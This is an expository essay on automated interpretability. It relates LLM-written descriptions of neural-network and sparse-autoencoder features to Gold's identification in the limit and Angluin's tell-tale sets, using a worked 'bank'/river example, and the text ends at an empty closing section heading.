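# What can be learned about a neural network feature from positive examples alone

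## Features, descriptions and positive examples

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Much of this work examines one small part of the network at a time. A researcher picks a unit, looks at inputs that activate it, and writes a short description of what those inputs have in common, such as "days of the week" or "text in Arabic script". Modern networks have far too many units for people to examine, so language models now write many of the descriptions. The person or model writing a description usually sees only inputs that activate the unit. Learning theorists call these positive examples, and they have long studied when a set of positive examples identifies a single rule and when several rules fit it, a question that also applies to descriptions of units.

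### Features and thresholds

The simplest unit is a neuron, which computes one number from the numbers it receives. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows a unit to be any function that assigns a single number to each network input. A feature is a unit in this broad sense, and the number is its value, or activation, on that input.

Neurons are often awkward to describe because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To get cleaner units they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal state as a combination of a few features out of a large stock. If x is the list of neuron values at some point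 in a text, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i, dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of neuron values, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature values, so most of the fᵢ(x) are zero on any one input. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, with fewer than 1% of them non-zero on a given input.

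A feature can take a range of values, while a description in words usually just sorts inputs into those that fit and those that do not. To compare the two, researchers choose a threshold and call an input an activating example if the feature's value exceeds it, and a non-activating example otherwise. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) counted every value above zero as activating in a language network. In an image network, they set a separate threshold for each neuron so that only the top 0.5% of pixels exceeded it.

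The choice of threshold changes the set of examples that the description has to match. One feature that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The Arabic share is 25% among tokens that barely activate the feature and 98% among tokens with a value above 5. So "text in Arabic script" describes nearly all the activating examples at a threshold of 5, but only about four fifths of them at a threshold of zero.

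### Descriptions as hypotheses

Once the threshold is in place, a description can be right or wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treat a description as standing for a set of strings, its extension. They read it as the hypothesis that the feature's value is above zero on an input if and only if the input belongs to that set. The "only if" is easy to overlook. If "days of the week" is the right description, the feature must activate on "Thursday", and it must also not activate on anything that is not a day of the week.

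The extension of a description in ordinary language has somewhat unclear boundaries. Huang and colleagues give the example "years between 2000 and 2003". Readers may disagree about whether it includes 2000 and 2003, and it also covers indirect expressions such as "the year before 2002". Such an extension is infinite, so any test can use only a finite sample of it.

Even so, researchers can derive predictions from a description and check them. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a network that predicts the structure of biological molecules. If a feature "fires on zinc-coordination residues", its activations should cluster at the zinc-binding sites that biologists have already annotated. Across 17 features, every claim about the type of residue (the amino acid at a given position) held up, as expected, since the describer had seen the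 highlighted residues. Claims about the surrounding context held up in 11 of 16 testable cases. A failed prediction is evidence against that description, but a different description might still fit the feature.

We also need to specify, at least in principle, which descriptions are possible. Learning theorists call the set of candidates that a learner considers before seeing any example the hypothesis class. Mu and Andreas explicitly defined theirs as logical combinations of labelled concepts up to a fixed length, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A language model that writes free English has no such list, so its hypothesis class is whatever it might plausibly have written.

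### The usual procedure

The standard way to produce descriptions goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 described the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how the procedure works for SAE features.

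To collect examples, Paulo and colleagues ran their models over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. The choice of corpus limits what anyone can learn about the features. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never activated on this sample. That share fell to 1% when the group used a text collection closer to the model's training data.

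The next step is to pick snippets for the explainer, the language model that writes the description. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 activating snippets per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. For one feature, the snippets included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described the feature as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal.

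Finally, a language model is given another prompt to score the description. It receives the description without the feature's values and predicts where the feature is active. Bills and colleagues asked for a predicted value at every token and correlated the predictions with the real values. Paulo and colleagues mostly ask the scorer to tell activating snippets from non-activating ones. Neither method compares the description with a ground-truth description, because nobody has one for a learned feature, as Kim and colleagues point out.

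Since 2023, SAE features have largely replaced neurons as the object of study, and a single project can now cover millions of them. Some systems now work as agents that propose a description, test it and revise it. Other researchers try to avoid collecting examples for each feature. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to produce a description directly from a feature's direction dᵢ. The final step uses no snippets, but the model learns from descriptions that other systems inferred from top-activating texts. A filter discards the less coherent descriptions, but any bias in the rest can pass into the new model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates a network's whole internal state at one moment into text. This addresses a different question, what the state contains on a particular input, and Anthropic warns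 that the text can be wrong. Summarising a feature's top-activating examples remains "a prominent approach", according to Meng and colleagues.

### Four descriptions of the same twenty snippets

A small invented example shows where the difficulty lies. Take a corpus of 10,000 snippets. The word "bank" occurs in 200 of them, 500 are about rivers, and 20 are about rivers and also contain "bank". Four descriptions of a feature compete: "bank" in river text, with an extension of 20 snippets; "bank" anywhere, with 200; river text, with 500; and any text, with all 10,000. (The round numbers keep the arithmetic easy. Real SAE features are much rarer: Paulo and colleagues put activating examples at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts.)

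Suppose the explainer receives twenty activating snippets, all of them riverside scenes with the word "bank", such as a heron standing on the bank or a boat tied up at the far bank. Four descriptions fit every snippet: any text, text about rivers, the word "bank" anywhere, and, most narrowly, the word "bank" in text about rivers. The snippets rule out other descriptions, such as "text about money", because they activate the feature and have nothing to do with money. But they can't be used to distinguish between the four that fit, and more snippets of the same sort would not help.

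Very different features could have these same twenty snippets as their strongest examples. One feature might activate on them and nothing else. Another might activate on "bank" everywhere, including in text about loans and overdrafts, but most strongly when the word means a riverbank. If the researcher shows the explainer only the top twenty snippets, the two features look identical. Taking the top twenty amounts to setting a very high activation threshold, and a description that is correct at that threshold may be badly wrong when the threshold is zero.

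A sensible explainer would never answer "any text", because of background knowledge that features are sparse, meaning they are inactive on most inputs. This knowledge doesn't come from the snippets, which show only inputs that activate the feature.

Something similar happens in image networks. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes how a neuron that responds to cartons can be labelled "cat", because the photographs that activate it often show cats sitting in cartons. Like the river in the snippets, the cat appears in the examples because it often occurs alongside whatever the unit responds to.

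### Two kinds of error

A description overgeneralizes when it covers inputs that do not activate the feature, and undergeneralizes when it leaves out inputs that do. The table shows both errors for the four candidates. In each cell, the first number is how many snippets the description covers that do not activate the feature, and the second is how many activating snippets it leaves out.

| Description | Feature activates on "bank" in river text | on "bank" anywhere | on river text | on any text |
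|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" in river text | 0 / 0 | 0 / 180 | 0 / 480 | 0 / 9,980 |
| "Bank" anywhere | 180 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 180 / 480 | 0 / 9,800 |
| River text | 480 / 0 | 480 / 180 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 9,500 |
| Any text | 9,980 / 0 | 9,800 / 0 | 9,500 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

A description can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. This happens if the feature activates on the word "bank" in any context but the explainer describes it as activating on text about rivers. The description then wrongly includes 480 river snippets that don't contain "bank" and misses 180 snippets that use "bank" in other senses.

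Precision is the share of a description's extension that activates the feature, and overgeneralization lowers it. Recall is the share of activating inputs that the description covers, and undergeneralization lowers it. In the case just given, "river text" has a precision of 4% (20 out of 500) and a recall of 10% (20 out of 200). On the twenty snippets that the explainer saw, "river text" and the other three candidates all have a recall of 100%.

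Positive examples can show that a description is too narrow. A single activating snippet about a loan, for example, would show this for the description "bank" in river text. But positive examples cannot show that a description is too broad, because a broader description covers everything that a narrower one covers. Only an input on which the feature does not activate can show that.

Both errors occur in practice. Huang and colleagues found that a GPT-2 XL neuron with the description "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did activate on one about Philadelphia. The research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. According to the credits of the paper by Bills and colleagues, which introduced the procedure, Leo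 Gao found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the explanations were overly broad.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a case closer to the "bank" example. The snippets that most strongly activated one feature all came from worked reasoning, including a step of algebra and a plan for recommending online courses, so "reasoning" would have been a natural description. But the feature was equally active on plain descriptions of objects and artwork that used the same technical vocabulary, and inactive on some paraphrases of the original snippets, so a lexical description was better.

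The threshold also affects the balance between the two errors. If a researcher raises it and keeps the same description, fewer inputs count as activating, but the description still covers the same inputs. It then covers at least as many silent inputs as before and misses no more activating ones. We can't tell much from a claim that a description is too broad or too narrow unless we know the threshold.

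### Positive examples as a choice

Learning theorists pay a lot of attention to positive examples partly because of how children learn language. On the usual account, a child learning a first language hears sentences that people say but rarely gets reliable information about which strings of words are not sentences, so the child has to learn mainly from positive examples.

An interpreter is in a much better position. Anthropic noted in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once and test the network's response to any possible input. In the "bank" example, a researcher could type "The bank approved the loan" and look at the feature's value. If the feature activates, it can't be a feature for river text or for "bank" in river text, and if it doesn't activate, it can't be a feature for "bank" anywhere or for any text.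 Often the researcher doesn't need to write a new input, because running the model over the corpus produces a value for every snippet, so the non-activating examples are already available when the explainer receives its twenty positives.

There are practical reasons for leaving out non-activating snippets. An explainer can read only so many snippets, and for a rare feature nearly every snippet in the corpus is non-activating, and most of those are unrelated to the feature. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that Bills and colleagues found that strongly activating texts helped the explainer more than random texts did, so they ran the model on 50,000 texts and gave the explainer the top 20.

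*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives its explainer ten activating and ten non-activating documents for each feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is closer to common practice. Its explainer sees up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's non-zero range. The inactive examples, including up to 50 on which a similar feature is active, go only to the scorer. Scoring can reveal that a description is too broad, but only after the explainer has written it without seeing any inactive examples.

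## When positive examples can identify a description in the limit

An explainer usually sees a few dozen activating snippets. Suppose instead that it kept receiving activating inputs forever and could revise its description after each one. In a 1967 paper on language learning, E. Mark Gold worked out when a learner in this idealised situation is certain to end up with the right answer. Unlimited positive examples are enough for some sets of candidate descriptions but not for others, depending on how the descriptions overlap.

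### Gold's model

Gold treated a language as a set of strings. Johnson (2004) stresses in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that the main argument does not depend on the internal structure of the strings, and that a string can contain as much information about its context as we like. We can therefore read "string" as an input to a network, "language" as the extension of a description, and "class of languages" as a hypothesis class.

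In this model, a learner is any rule that receives an endless stream of examples, one at a time, and after each one makes a new guess based on all the examples so far. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes the two kinds of stream that Gold considered. A text for a set is an endless sequence that contains every member of the set and nothing else, in any order and with repeats allowed. An informant is an endless sequence of all possible strings, each labeled by whether it belongs to the set.

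The learner identifies a set in the limit from text if, on every text for that set, its guesses eventually settle permanently on one correct description. It gets no feedback on its guesses and doesn't have to detect when they have settled. The number of examples it needs can vary between texts.

This definition is trivial for a single description. A learner that answers "text in Arabic script" whatever it sees identifies that description from its first guess, without learning anything. Gold therefore asked about classes. A learner identifies a class if it can identify every member without knowing in advance which one its examples come from. Johnson criticises several authors for missing this, including a group who wrote that relative clauses might make a language unlearnable. No single language is unlearnable in Gold's sense, however complex. Even an infinite class is easy to identify if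 no two members share a string, because the first example then shows which member it came from. So whether positive examples identify "the word 'bank'" depends on which other descriptions are in the class.

### One infinite set and its finite subsets

The class of all finite sets is identifiable in the limit from positive examples alone. The learner guesses the set of examples seen so far, and this guess is correct once every member has appeared. But if we add a single infinite set to the class, no learner can identify every set in the enlarged class.

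To see why, suppose a class contains an infinite set L = {s₁, s₂, s₃, …} and every finite subset of L. For any learner that identifies all the finite subsets, we can build a stream as follows.

1. Present s₁ again and again. If this went on for ever it would be a text for {s₁}, so the learner must at some point guess {s₁}.
2. As soon as it does, present s₂ again and again. The stream would now be a text for {s₁, s₂}, so the learner must at some point guess {s₁, s₂}.
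3. Go on in the same way with s₃, s₄ and every later member.

The finished stream contains every member of L and nothing else, so it is a text for L. But the learner guesses a finite set at infinitely many points in the stream, so it never settles on L.

The argument applies even to a learner with unlimited memory and computing power. Johnson shows that it works for any class that contains an infinite chain of growing sets together with their union. He also explains why a built-in bias doesn't help. A learner that favours simple descriptions, or drops a broad guess when the examples it predicts don't appear, is still a rule that turns examples into guesses, so the same construction makes it fail.

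Unrestricted English is a hypothesis class of this kind because it can describe any finite set of inputs by listing them, as well as infinite sets such as "text about rivers". Suppose that a thousand sentences about rivers have activated a feature. The feature may respond to river text in general, or only to those thousand sentences. No rule for choosing between such descriptions is right in every case, even with unlimited positive examples.

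An informant removes the difficulty for every countable class, meaning one whose members we can arrange in a numbered list D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. The learner guesses the first entry that agrees with all the labels so far. Suppose that the correct set first appears at place z. Each of the z − 1 entries before it differs from the correct set on at least one string. That string eventually arrives with its label, and the entry drops out. After finitely many examples all the earlier entries have gone, and D_z can never drop out, so the guess stays at D_z. (Gold also required the learner to be a computable procedure, which restricts the result somewhat. Johnson reports that Gold's positive result covers the primitive recursive languages, a very broad class, but not all languages that a program can decide.)

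The same method can fail on a text, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe in *Language Generation in the Limit*. If an entry before place z contains the whole correct set and something more, every example in the text fits it, so the learner never moves past it. Entries that leave out part of the correct set still drop out. Overgeneralization is therefore the only obstacle to identifying a countable class from text.

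### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes avoid this obstacle. Her condition uses what she called a tell-tale set, which for L is a finite subset of L that no proper subset of L in the class contains. Once the learner has seen every member of the tell-tale set, it can guess L without risking that the correct set is a proper subset of L.

*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) gives the theorem in its simplest form: a countable class is identifiable in the limit from text if and only if every set in it has a tell-tale set. Angluin's own version concerned learners that are computer programs, which also need access to the tell-tale sets. According to *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026), a program must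 be able to take the index of any set in the class and list a tell-tale set for it. Lange and colleagues add that the program need not signal when the list is complete.

The condition is sufficient because it allows a simple strategy. The learner guesses the first set in its numbered list that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared. If this guess, L, is wrong, the true set can't be a smaller set inside L, because it contains L's tell-tale. It must therefore have a member outside L, and the learner abandons L when that member appears. In this way the learner eliminates the wrong guesses that come before the true set in the list.

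The condition is also necessary. Suppose that some learner identifies L. Lange and colleagues explain that there must be a finite run of examples from L after which no further example from L changes the learner's guess. Otherwise, we could keep extending the run into a text for L on which the learner keeps changing its guess forever. The examples in that run form a tell-tale set. If a proper subset of L in the class contained them all, we could begin a text for that subset with the same run, and the learner would wrongly keep guessing L.

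Checking every set for a tell-tale can be laborious, so Angluin also gave a quicker test. A class has finite thickness if each string belongs to only finitely many of its sets, and every such class is identifiable from text. To build a tell-tale for L, we start with any member s. Only finitely many sets in the class that are proper subsets of L contain s, and for each of them we add one member of L that it lacks. For example, the class containing the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on has finite thickness. The number 12 belongs to only six of these sets. Some classes without finite thickness are also identifiable, such as the class of all finite sets, in which every string belongs to infinitely many sets.

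Finite thickness also matters for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as the one described earlier that was active on four kinds of text. Lange and colleagues report that if a class of simple descriptions has finite thickness, the class of all combinations of up to four of them joined by "or" is identifiable too. The same holds for any other fixed maximum, but there is no guarantee without a maximum. For example, the class that consists of "everything" and each single string has finite thickness, but combining any number of its members produces every finite set and one infinite set, which is the class that Gold proved unlearnable.

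### The "bank" descriptions again

The four descriptions of the riverside snippets form a finite class, so each of them has a tell-tale set.

| Description | Smaller candidates | A tell-tale set |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank" in river text | None | Any one snippet it covers |
| "Bank" anywhere | "Bank" in river text | One of the 180 "bank" snippets that are not about rivers |
| River text | "Bank" in river text | One of the 480 river snippets without "bank" |
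| Any text | The other three | One of the 9,320 snippets with neither rivers nor "bank" |

A learner can identify this class by always guessing the smallest description that covers everything seen so far. After snippets about a heron on the bank and a boat at the far bank, it guesses "bank" in river text. If the next snippet is about a bank loan, it switches to "bank" anywhere. If the one after that describes a canoe trip without mentioning a bank, only "any text" still fits. The smallest candidate is always unique, because the snippets covered by both "bank" anywhere and river text are exactly those covered by "bank" in river text. Whichever of the four descriptions is correct, the learner ends up guessing it on every text for that description, because the required tell-tale eventually appears.

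The learner can't tell when this has happened. While its guess is "bank" in river text, all four descriptions remain possible, and the next snippet could be about a loan. Positive examples can confirm only "any text", by eliminating the other three descriptions.

No fixed number of examples is always enough, either. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a class of two sets, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. The right strategy is to guess "even length" until an odd-length string appears. But after a million even-length strings, either set could still be the true one, so a learner that had to commit then could be wrong.

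The guarantee also requires every activating input to appear in the stream eventually. If the explainer receives only the snippets that activate the feature most strongly, the stream is a text for a smaller set, the inputs above a high threshold. The learner may then settle permanently on a description too narrow for the whole feature.

### Exceptions

The "bank" class is small, and its rival descriptions differ on many snippets. Positive examples are much less useful when the rivals differ from a description by a single exception. One such class contains "every input" and, for each input s, "every input except s". Any finite set of inputs leaves out some input s, so "every input except s" contains the whole set and is smaller than "every input". "Every input" therefore has no tell-tale set, and no learner can identify this class from text.

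*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives a direct argument using the integers as inputs. An opponent presents the integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, but holds one back. The learner must eventually guess "all integers except that one", since this may be true. The opponent then releases the missing integer and holds back another that has not yet appeared. If this continues forever, every integer appears, so the stream is a text for all the integers, yet the learner guesses infinitely often that one is missing.

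The trouble comes from having both kinds of description in one class. If we remove "every input" and keep only the descriptions with one exception, the class becomes identifiable. The learner fixes an order for all inputs and guesses that the exception is the first one it has not yet seen. Every input before the real exception eventually turns up and the exception never does, so the guess settles on the real exception. Positive examples can therefore locate an exception if we already know there is exactly one, but they can't establish that there is none.

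The same holds if we replace "every input" with any description that covers infinitely many inputs, such as "the word 'bank'". If the description covers only finitely many inputs, or the list of possible exceptions is finite, a tell-tale set exists but may be very large. Mansouri and colleagues work this out for strings of zeros and ones, where the possible exceptions are all the strings shorter than some length ℓ. There are 2^ℓ − 1 of these, and a tell-tale for "every string" must include them all. For ℓ = 20 that is more than a million examples. In our corpus of 10,000 snippets, we would need all 200 snippets containing "bank" to establish that "bank" anywhere has no exceptions.

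Positive examples can rule out exceptions that cover a whole kind of input more easily than narrower ones. For instance, a single activating code snippet refutes the hypothesis that a feature for "bank" never activates in computer code, and ten well-chosen snippets may be enough to rule out ten such exceptions. The feature could still activate on some code snippets with "bank" and not on others. The "days of the week" neuron that didn't activate on a sentence about Thursday had this kind of narrower exception, and examples with other days would not have revealed it.

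### Learners that avoid overgeneralizing

A conservative learner changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. Such a learner can identify a class from text only if it never overgeneralizes. If it guessed a set that contained the target and something more, no later example would contradict the guess, so the learner would never correct it.

When learners must be computer programs, this caution limits what they can identify. Lange and colleagues describe a class that an ordinary learner can identify from text but a conservative one can't. For each program numbered k, the class contains an infinite set of strings that carry the tag k. If program k eventually stops, the class also contains finite portions of that set, whose sizes depend on how long the program ran. An ordinary learner guesses the infinite set and runs the program in the background. If the program stops, the learner switches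 to the smallest portion that fits its examples. A conservative learner may not switch in this way, so it must be sure that no finite portion fits before it guesses the infinite set. That would require knowing whether the program will ever stop, which no general procedure can determine.

*Characterizations of Class Preserving Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning* (Zeugmann, Lange and Kapur, 1992) notes that conservative learners can identify just as much as others from labelled examples, unlike with positive examples alone, at least for classes in which a program can decide membership. A negative example eventually contradicts any guess that is too broad, which gives the learner a legitimate reason to abandon it.

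Programs that may never stop are unlikely to matter to anyone who describes features, but caution can also make descriptions too narrow to be useful. To avoid any risk of overgeneralizing, an explainer would have to give the narrowest description that fits its snippets. Among our four candidates, this is "bank" in river text, which undergeneralizes if the feature responds to the word anywhere. In unrestricted English, the narrowest description is a list of the snippets themselves, which never overgeneralizes but gives no information about any other input. An explainer that writes "text about rivers" is generalizing beyond the snippets it has seen.

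### How far the results apply to features

Gold's theorem is about endless streams and infinite classes, and Johnson warns against reading too much into it. He mostly criticizes cognitive scientists who used the theorem to argue about whether children are born with knowledge of grammar, or who dismissed it for the wrong reasons. Several of his points also apply to features.

Identification in the limit requires the learner to succeed on every possible text, including one that an opponent has designed to mislead. Children do not face such opponents when they learn a language. Johnson compares the situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetic truth but has no effect on the sums that people actually do. Likewise, nobody arranges activating snippets to lead the explainer through an endless series of wrong descriptions.

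Johnson also distinguishes identification in the limit from acquiring a language. A child acquires a language within a few years, from normal speech, and may end up speaking a slightly different language from their parents. Gold's criterion requires exact success on a wider range of streams but sets no time limit, so a class of languages can pass one test and fail the other. Similarly, an explainer's description that is right for 98% of inputs would satisfy most researchers but fail Gold's criterion, while a learner that becomes correct only after a trillion snippets meets the criterion but would be useless in practice.

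Identification in the limit is also possible when the corpus is finite. A feature can then activate on only finitely many snippets, so the explainer can list the activating snippets it has seen, and the list is correct once they have all appeared. But the list doesn't cover inputs outside the corpus, which a description is supposed to do. If the explainer knew the corpus and knew that it had seen every activating snippet in it, it could infer that the feature is inactive on the rest, which would give it the equivalent of an informant for that corpus. An explainer that sees only a small selection of the activating snippets can't make this inference.

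The most important departure from Gold's assumptions is that a realistic explainer chooses from a finite list of candidates. Mu and Andreas searched logical formulas up to a maximum length, so there were finitely many, as there are of English descriptions of up to thirty words. Every finite class has finite thickness and is identifiable from text, so Gold's theorem doesn't rule out success for such an explainer. But any particular sample may still be inadequate, since even two candidates can remain tied after a million examples. Johnson makes the general point that a learner that has to be right after some fixed number of examples can fail when the candidates are any two sets with a member in common.

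Drawing examples at random isn't enough to make the exception class identifiable. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied independent random draws from a distribution that gives every member of the target some chance of appearing. If a class is identifiable in the limit, a learner can make its probability of error fall exponentially with the number of examples. Otherwise, no learner's probability of error is guaranteed to shrink to zero. A very regular order can help, however. Gold found that an enormous range of languages becomes identifiable if a simple enough program generates the text and the learner may answer with a program that lists the members of the set. Johnson calls this result an anomaly and sees no interesting psychological interpretation of it.

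Tell-tale sets are probably the most useful part of the theory for someone checking a particular description against a set of snippets. For each plausible narrower description, the person can check whether at least one snippet falls outside it. If the description is "the word 'bank'" and every snippet is about rivers, the check fails, and the snippets don't support that description over the narrower "the word 'bank' in text about rivers". The check can't rule out broader descriptions, such as "any text".

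### Generating activating inputs

Researchers often don't need an exact description. They commonly use a description, and test it, by writing new inputs that activate the feature. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked when a learner can do the corresponding task from text. Their learner sees members of an unknown infinite set and must produce new ones. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the set. They proved that this is possible for every countable class of infinite sets.

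Arithmetic progressions show how producing new members of a set can be easier than identifying the set. Suppose the unknown set is a progression of evenly spaced integers that either runs forever in both directions or has a starting point and runs forever upward. This class is not identifiable from text, because the learner can never be sure that a progression has no starting point below the numbers seen so far. But once the learner has seen 3 and 7, it can safely produce 11, 15, 19 and so on, because every progression in the class that contains 3 and 7 also contains those numbers.

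In general the examples may not guarantee any new member in this way, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a subtler method. The learner goes through a numbered list of the class and keeps each set that fits the examples and lies inside every earlier set that also fits. Each set it keeps therefore lies inside the one it kept before. After finitely many examples, the true set is among the kept sets and stays there. The learner can't tell which one it is, but every later set it keeps lies inside it. So the learner produces new members from the last kept set it has reached, which is at worst too narrow. As more examples arrive, it may move to narrower and narrower parts of the true set.

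The exception class cannot be identified in the limit, but it is easy to generate from. At step t the learner produces unseen inputs that come after the t-th place in a fixed order. If there is an exception, the learner eventually passes it and makes no further mistakes, but it never finds out whether there was one. Mansouri and colleagues show that no generator for this class can always succeed and also settle on a fixed set of outputs. They also ask when a generator can know that its outputs are valid, which requires that after finitely many examples all the remaining candidates share infinitely many members. This never happens in the exception class, because each unseen input is missing from some remaining candidate.

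These results matter when a researcher tests a description only by generating activating inputs. Suppose the feature responds to "bank" anywhere and the description is "bank" in river text. A language model writes fifty new riverside sentences containing the word, and all fifty activate the feature. They would also activate it if it responded to all river text or to any text. Because the researcher runs the network on each sentence, a sentence that failed to activate the feature would show that the description is too broad. But a perfect score doesn't show that the description leaves out nine tenths of the activating snippets. Even a description that is too broad can get a perfect score if the language model writes only the most typical examples.

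### Covering the whole set

We could also require the generated inputs to cover everything that activates the feature. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* that a learner can eventually produce all the unseen members of the target and nothing else if and only if the class is identifiable in the limit.

They also considered a looser requirement that lets the learner leave out finitely many members. A learner can meet it for some classes that are not identifiable, including the exception class, where the generator described above leaves out only the inputs up to place t. But the generator leaves out more inputs as t increases, and its output never stops changing. If the learner must also settle on a fixed set of outputs, it can meet the looser requirement only for identifiable classes.

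A learner can pass a generation test for a feature without having a correct description, because its valid outputs may not cover everything the feature represents. A researcher who seeks full coverage from positive examples alone faces the limits described above. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues show that negative examples remove these limits. For every countable class, a learner given strings from both inside and outside the target can produce valid outputs with full coverage.

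### Detecting descriptions that are too broad

Checking a description may be easier than finding one. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of checking problem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. A detector receives a text for an unknown set K of true statements, and it can find out whether any given statement belongs to a second set G, the possible outputs of a language model. It must eventually decide whether G contains anything outside K. If K is the set of inputs that activate a feature and G is the set of inputs that a proposed description covers, the detector must decide whether the description overgeneralizes.

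They proved that a class allows such a detector if and only if it is identifiable in the limit. Identifiability is sufficient because a learner that has identified K can check the possible inputs one by one for a member of G that is not in K, and will eventually find one if it exists.

For the other direction, suppose the learner has a detector and must identify K from a numbered list of candidates. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that leaves out part of K. Positive examples alone cannot reject a candidate for being too broad, but the detector eventually flags every candidate that contains something outside K. So the learner guesses the first candidate that fits the examples and that the detector has not flagged, and after finitely many steps this guess is K.

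With an informant, the detector is simple to build and works for every countable class. It checks for an input that belongs to G but has a negative label. Such an input eventually appears if and only if G overgeneralizes.

So checking a description against a growing set of activating inputs is no easier, in the limit, than identifying the feature from them. A reliable check exists for the four "bank" candidates, because that class is identifiable, but not for "the word 'bank'" with a possible unknown exception. The detector in this model can't test whether a chosen input belongs to K, but a researcher with access to the network can. The impossibility result applies to people who have only a collection of activating examples, such as readers of a published list of top snippets.

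### Several guesses and imperfect fits

An explainer could also give several descriptions instead of one. Charikar and colleagues analysed learners that return a list of k guesses, one of which must be correct from some point on. For the exception class, two guesses are enough. One is always "every input", and the other excludes only the first input not yet seen. Two guesses are not enough if there may be up to two exceptions. They showed that k guesses work if and only if the class can be split into k parts that are each identifiable. Three guesses are therefore enough for up to two exceptions, with one guess for no exceptions, one for a single exception and one for a pair. For some countable classes, no finite number of guesses is enough.

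We can't tell from the list alone which entry is correct. Charikar and colleagues point out that in ordinary classification, we could test the k hypotheses on more labelled data and keep the best. More positive examples don't allow this, because "every input" fits all of them whether or not there is an exception. Similarly, an explainer that returned all four "bank" descriptions would be right in a sense, but someone would still need inputs that don't activate the feature to rule out the broader descriptions.

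Researchers have also relaxed Gold's goal in other ways. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) mentions a variant from 1974 in which the final guess may differ slightly from the target. In another variant, from 2026, the learner also sees the steps by which a machine accepted each string, which is enough to identify languages across the standard hierarchy of grammars.

All of these models assume that some description in the class is exactly right, which is doubtful for a learned feature because it may not match any English phrase. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) drops this assumption. Examples come from an arbitrary distribution, and a description's error is the probability that it fails to cover a random example. For positive examples, this is one minus the recall. The learner must find a description whose error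 is close to the lowest in the class. It can approach the lowest error at a nearly exponential rate if some description in the class attains it, but progress can be arbitrarily slow if the class only contains descriptions that come ever closer to it.

This goal is achievable because it ignores overgeneralization. The inputs that a description wrongly includes are "statistically invisible" in a sample of positive examples, as Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju put it. If the class contains "any text", the learner can always give that answer and have zero error. A researcher who scores descriptions only by their recall on activating snippets is applying the same criterion.

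Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore also study a stricter goal, in which no smaller description in the class may have an equally low error. A learner can meet this goal at a nearly exponential rate if the examples can include a tell-tale set for one of the best-fitting descriptions. For some classes, any learner that succeeds in all such cases has an error probability that repeatedly comes close to one half on some distribution where the examples can't include such a set.

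Suppose a feature activates on "bank" in text about rivers and loans but not in text about blood banks. None of our four descriptions is exactly right. "Bank" anywhere and "any text" both cover all the activating snippets, and a loan snippet serves as a tell-tale for "bank" anywhere, so the learner settles on that narrower description, which is the best of the four by this standard. It still wrongly covers the snippets about blood banks, and the learner could not discover this error from any number of activating examples.

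## Version spaces and programming by example

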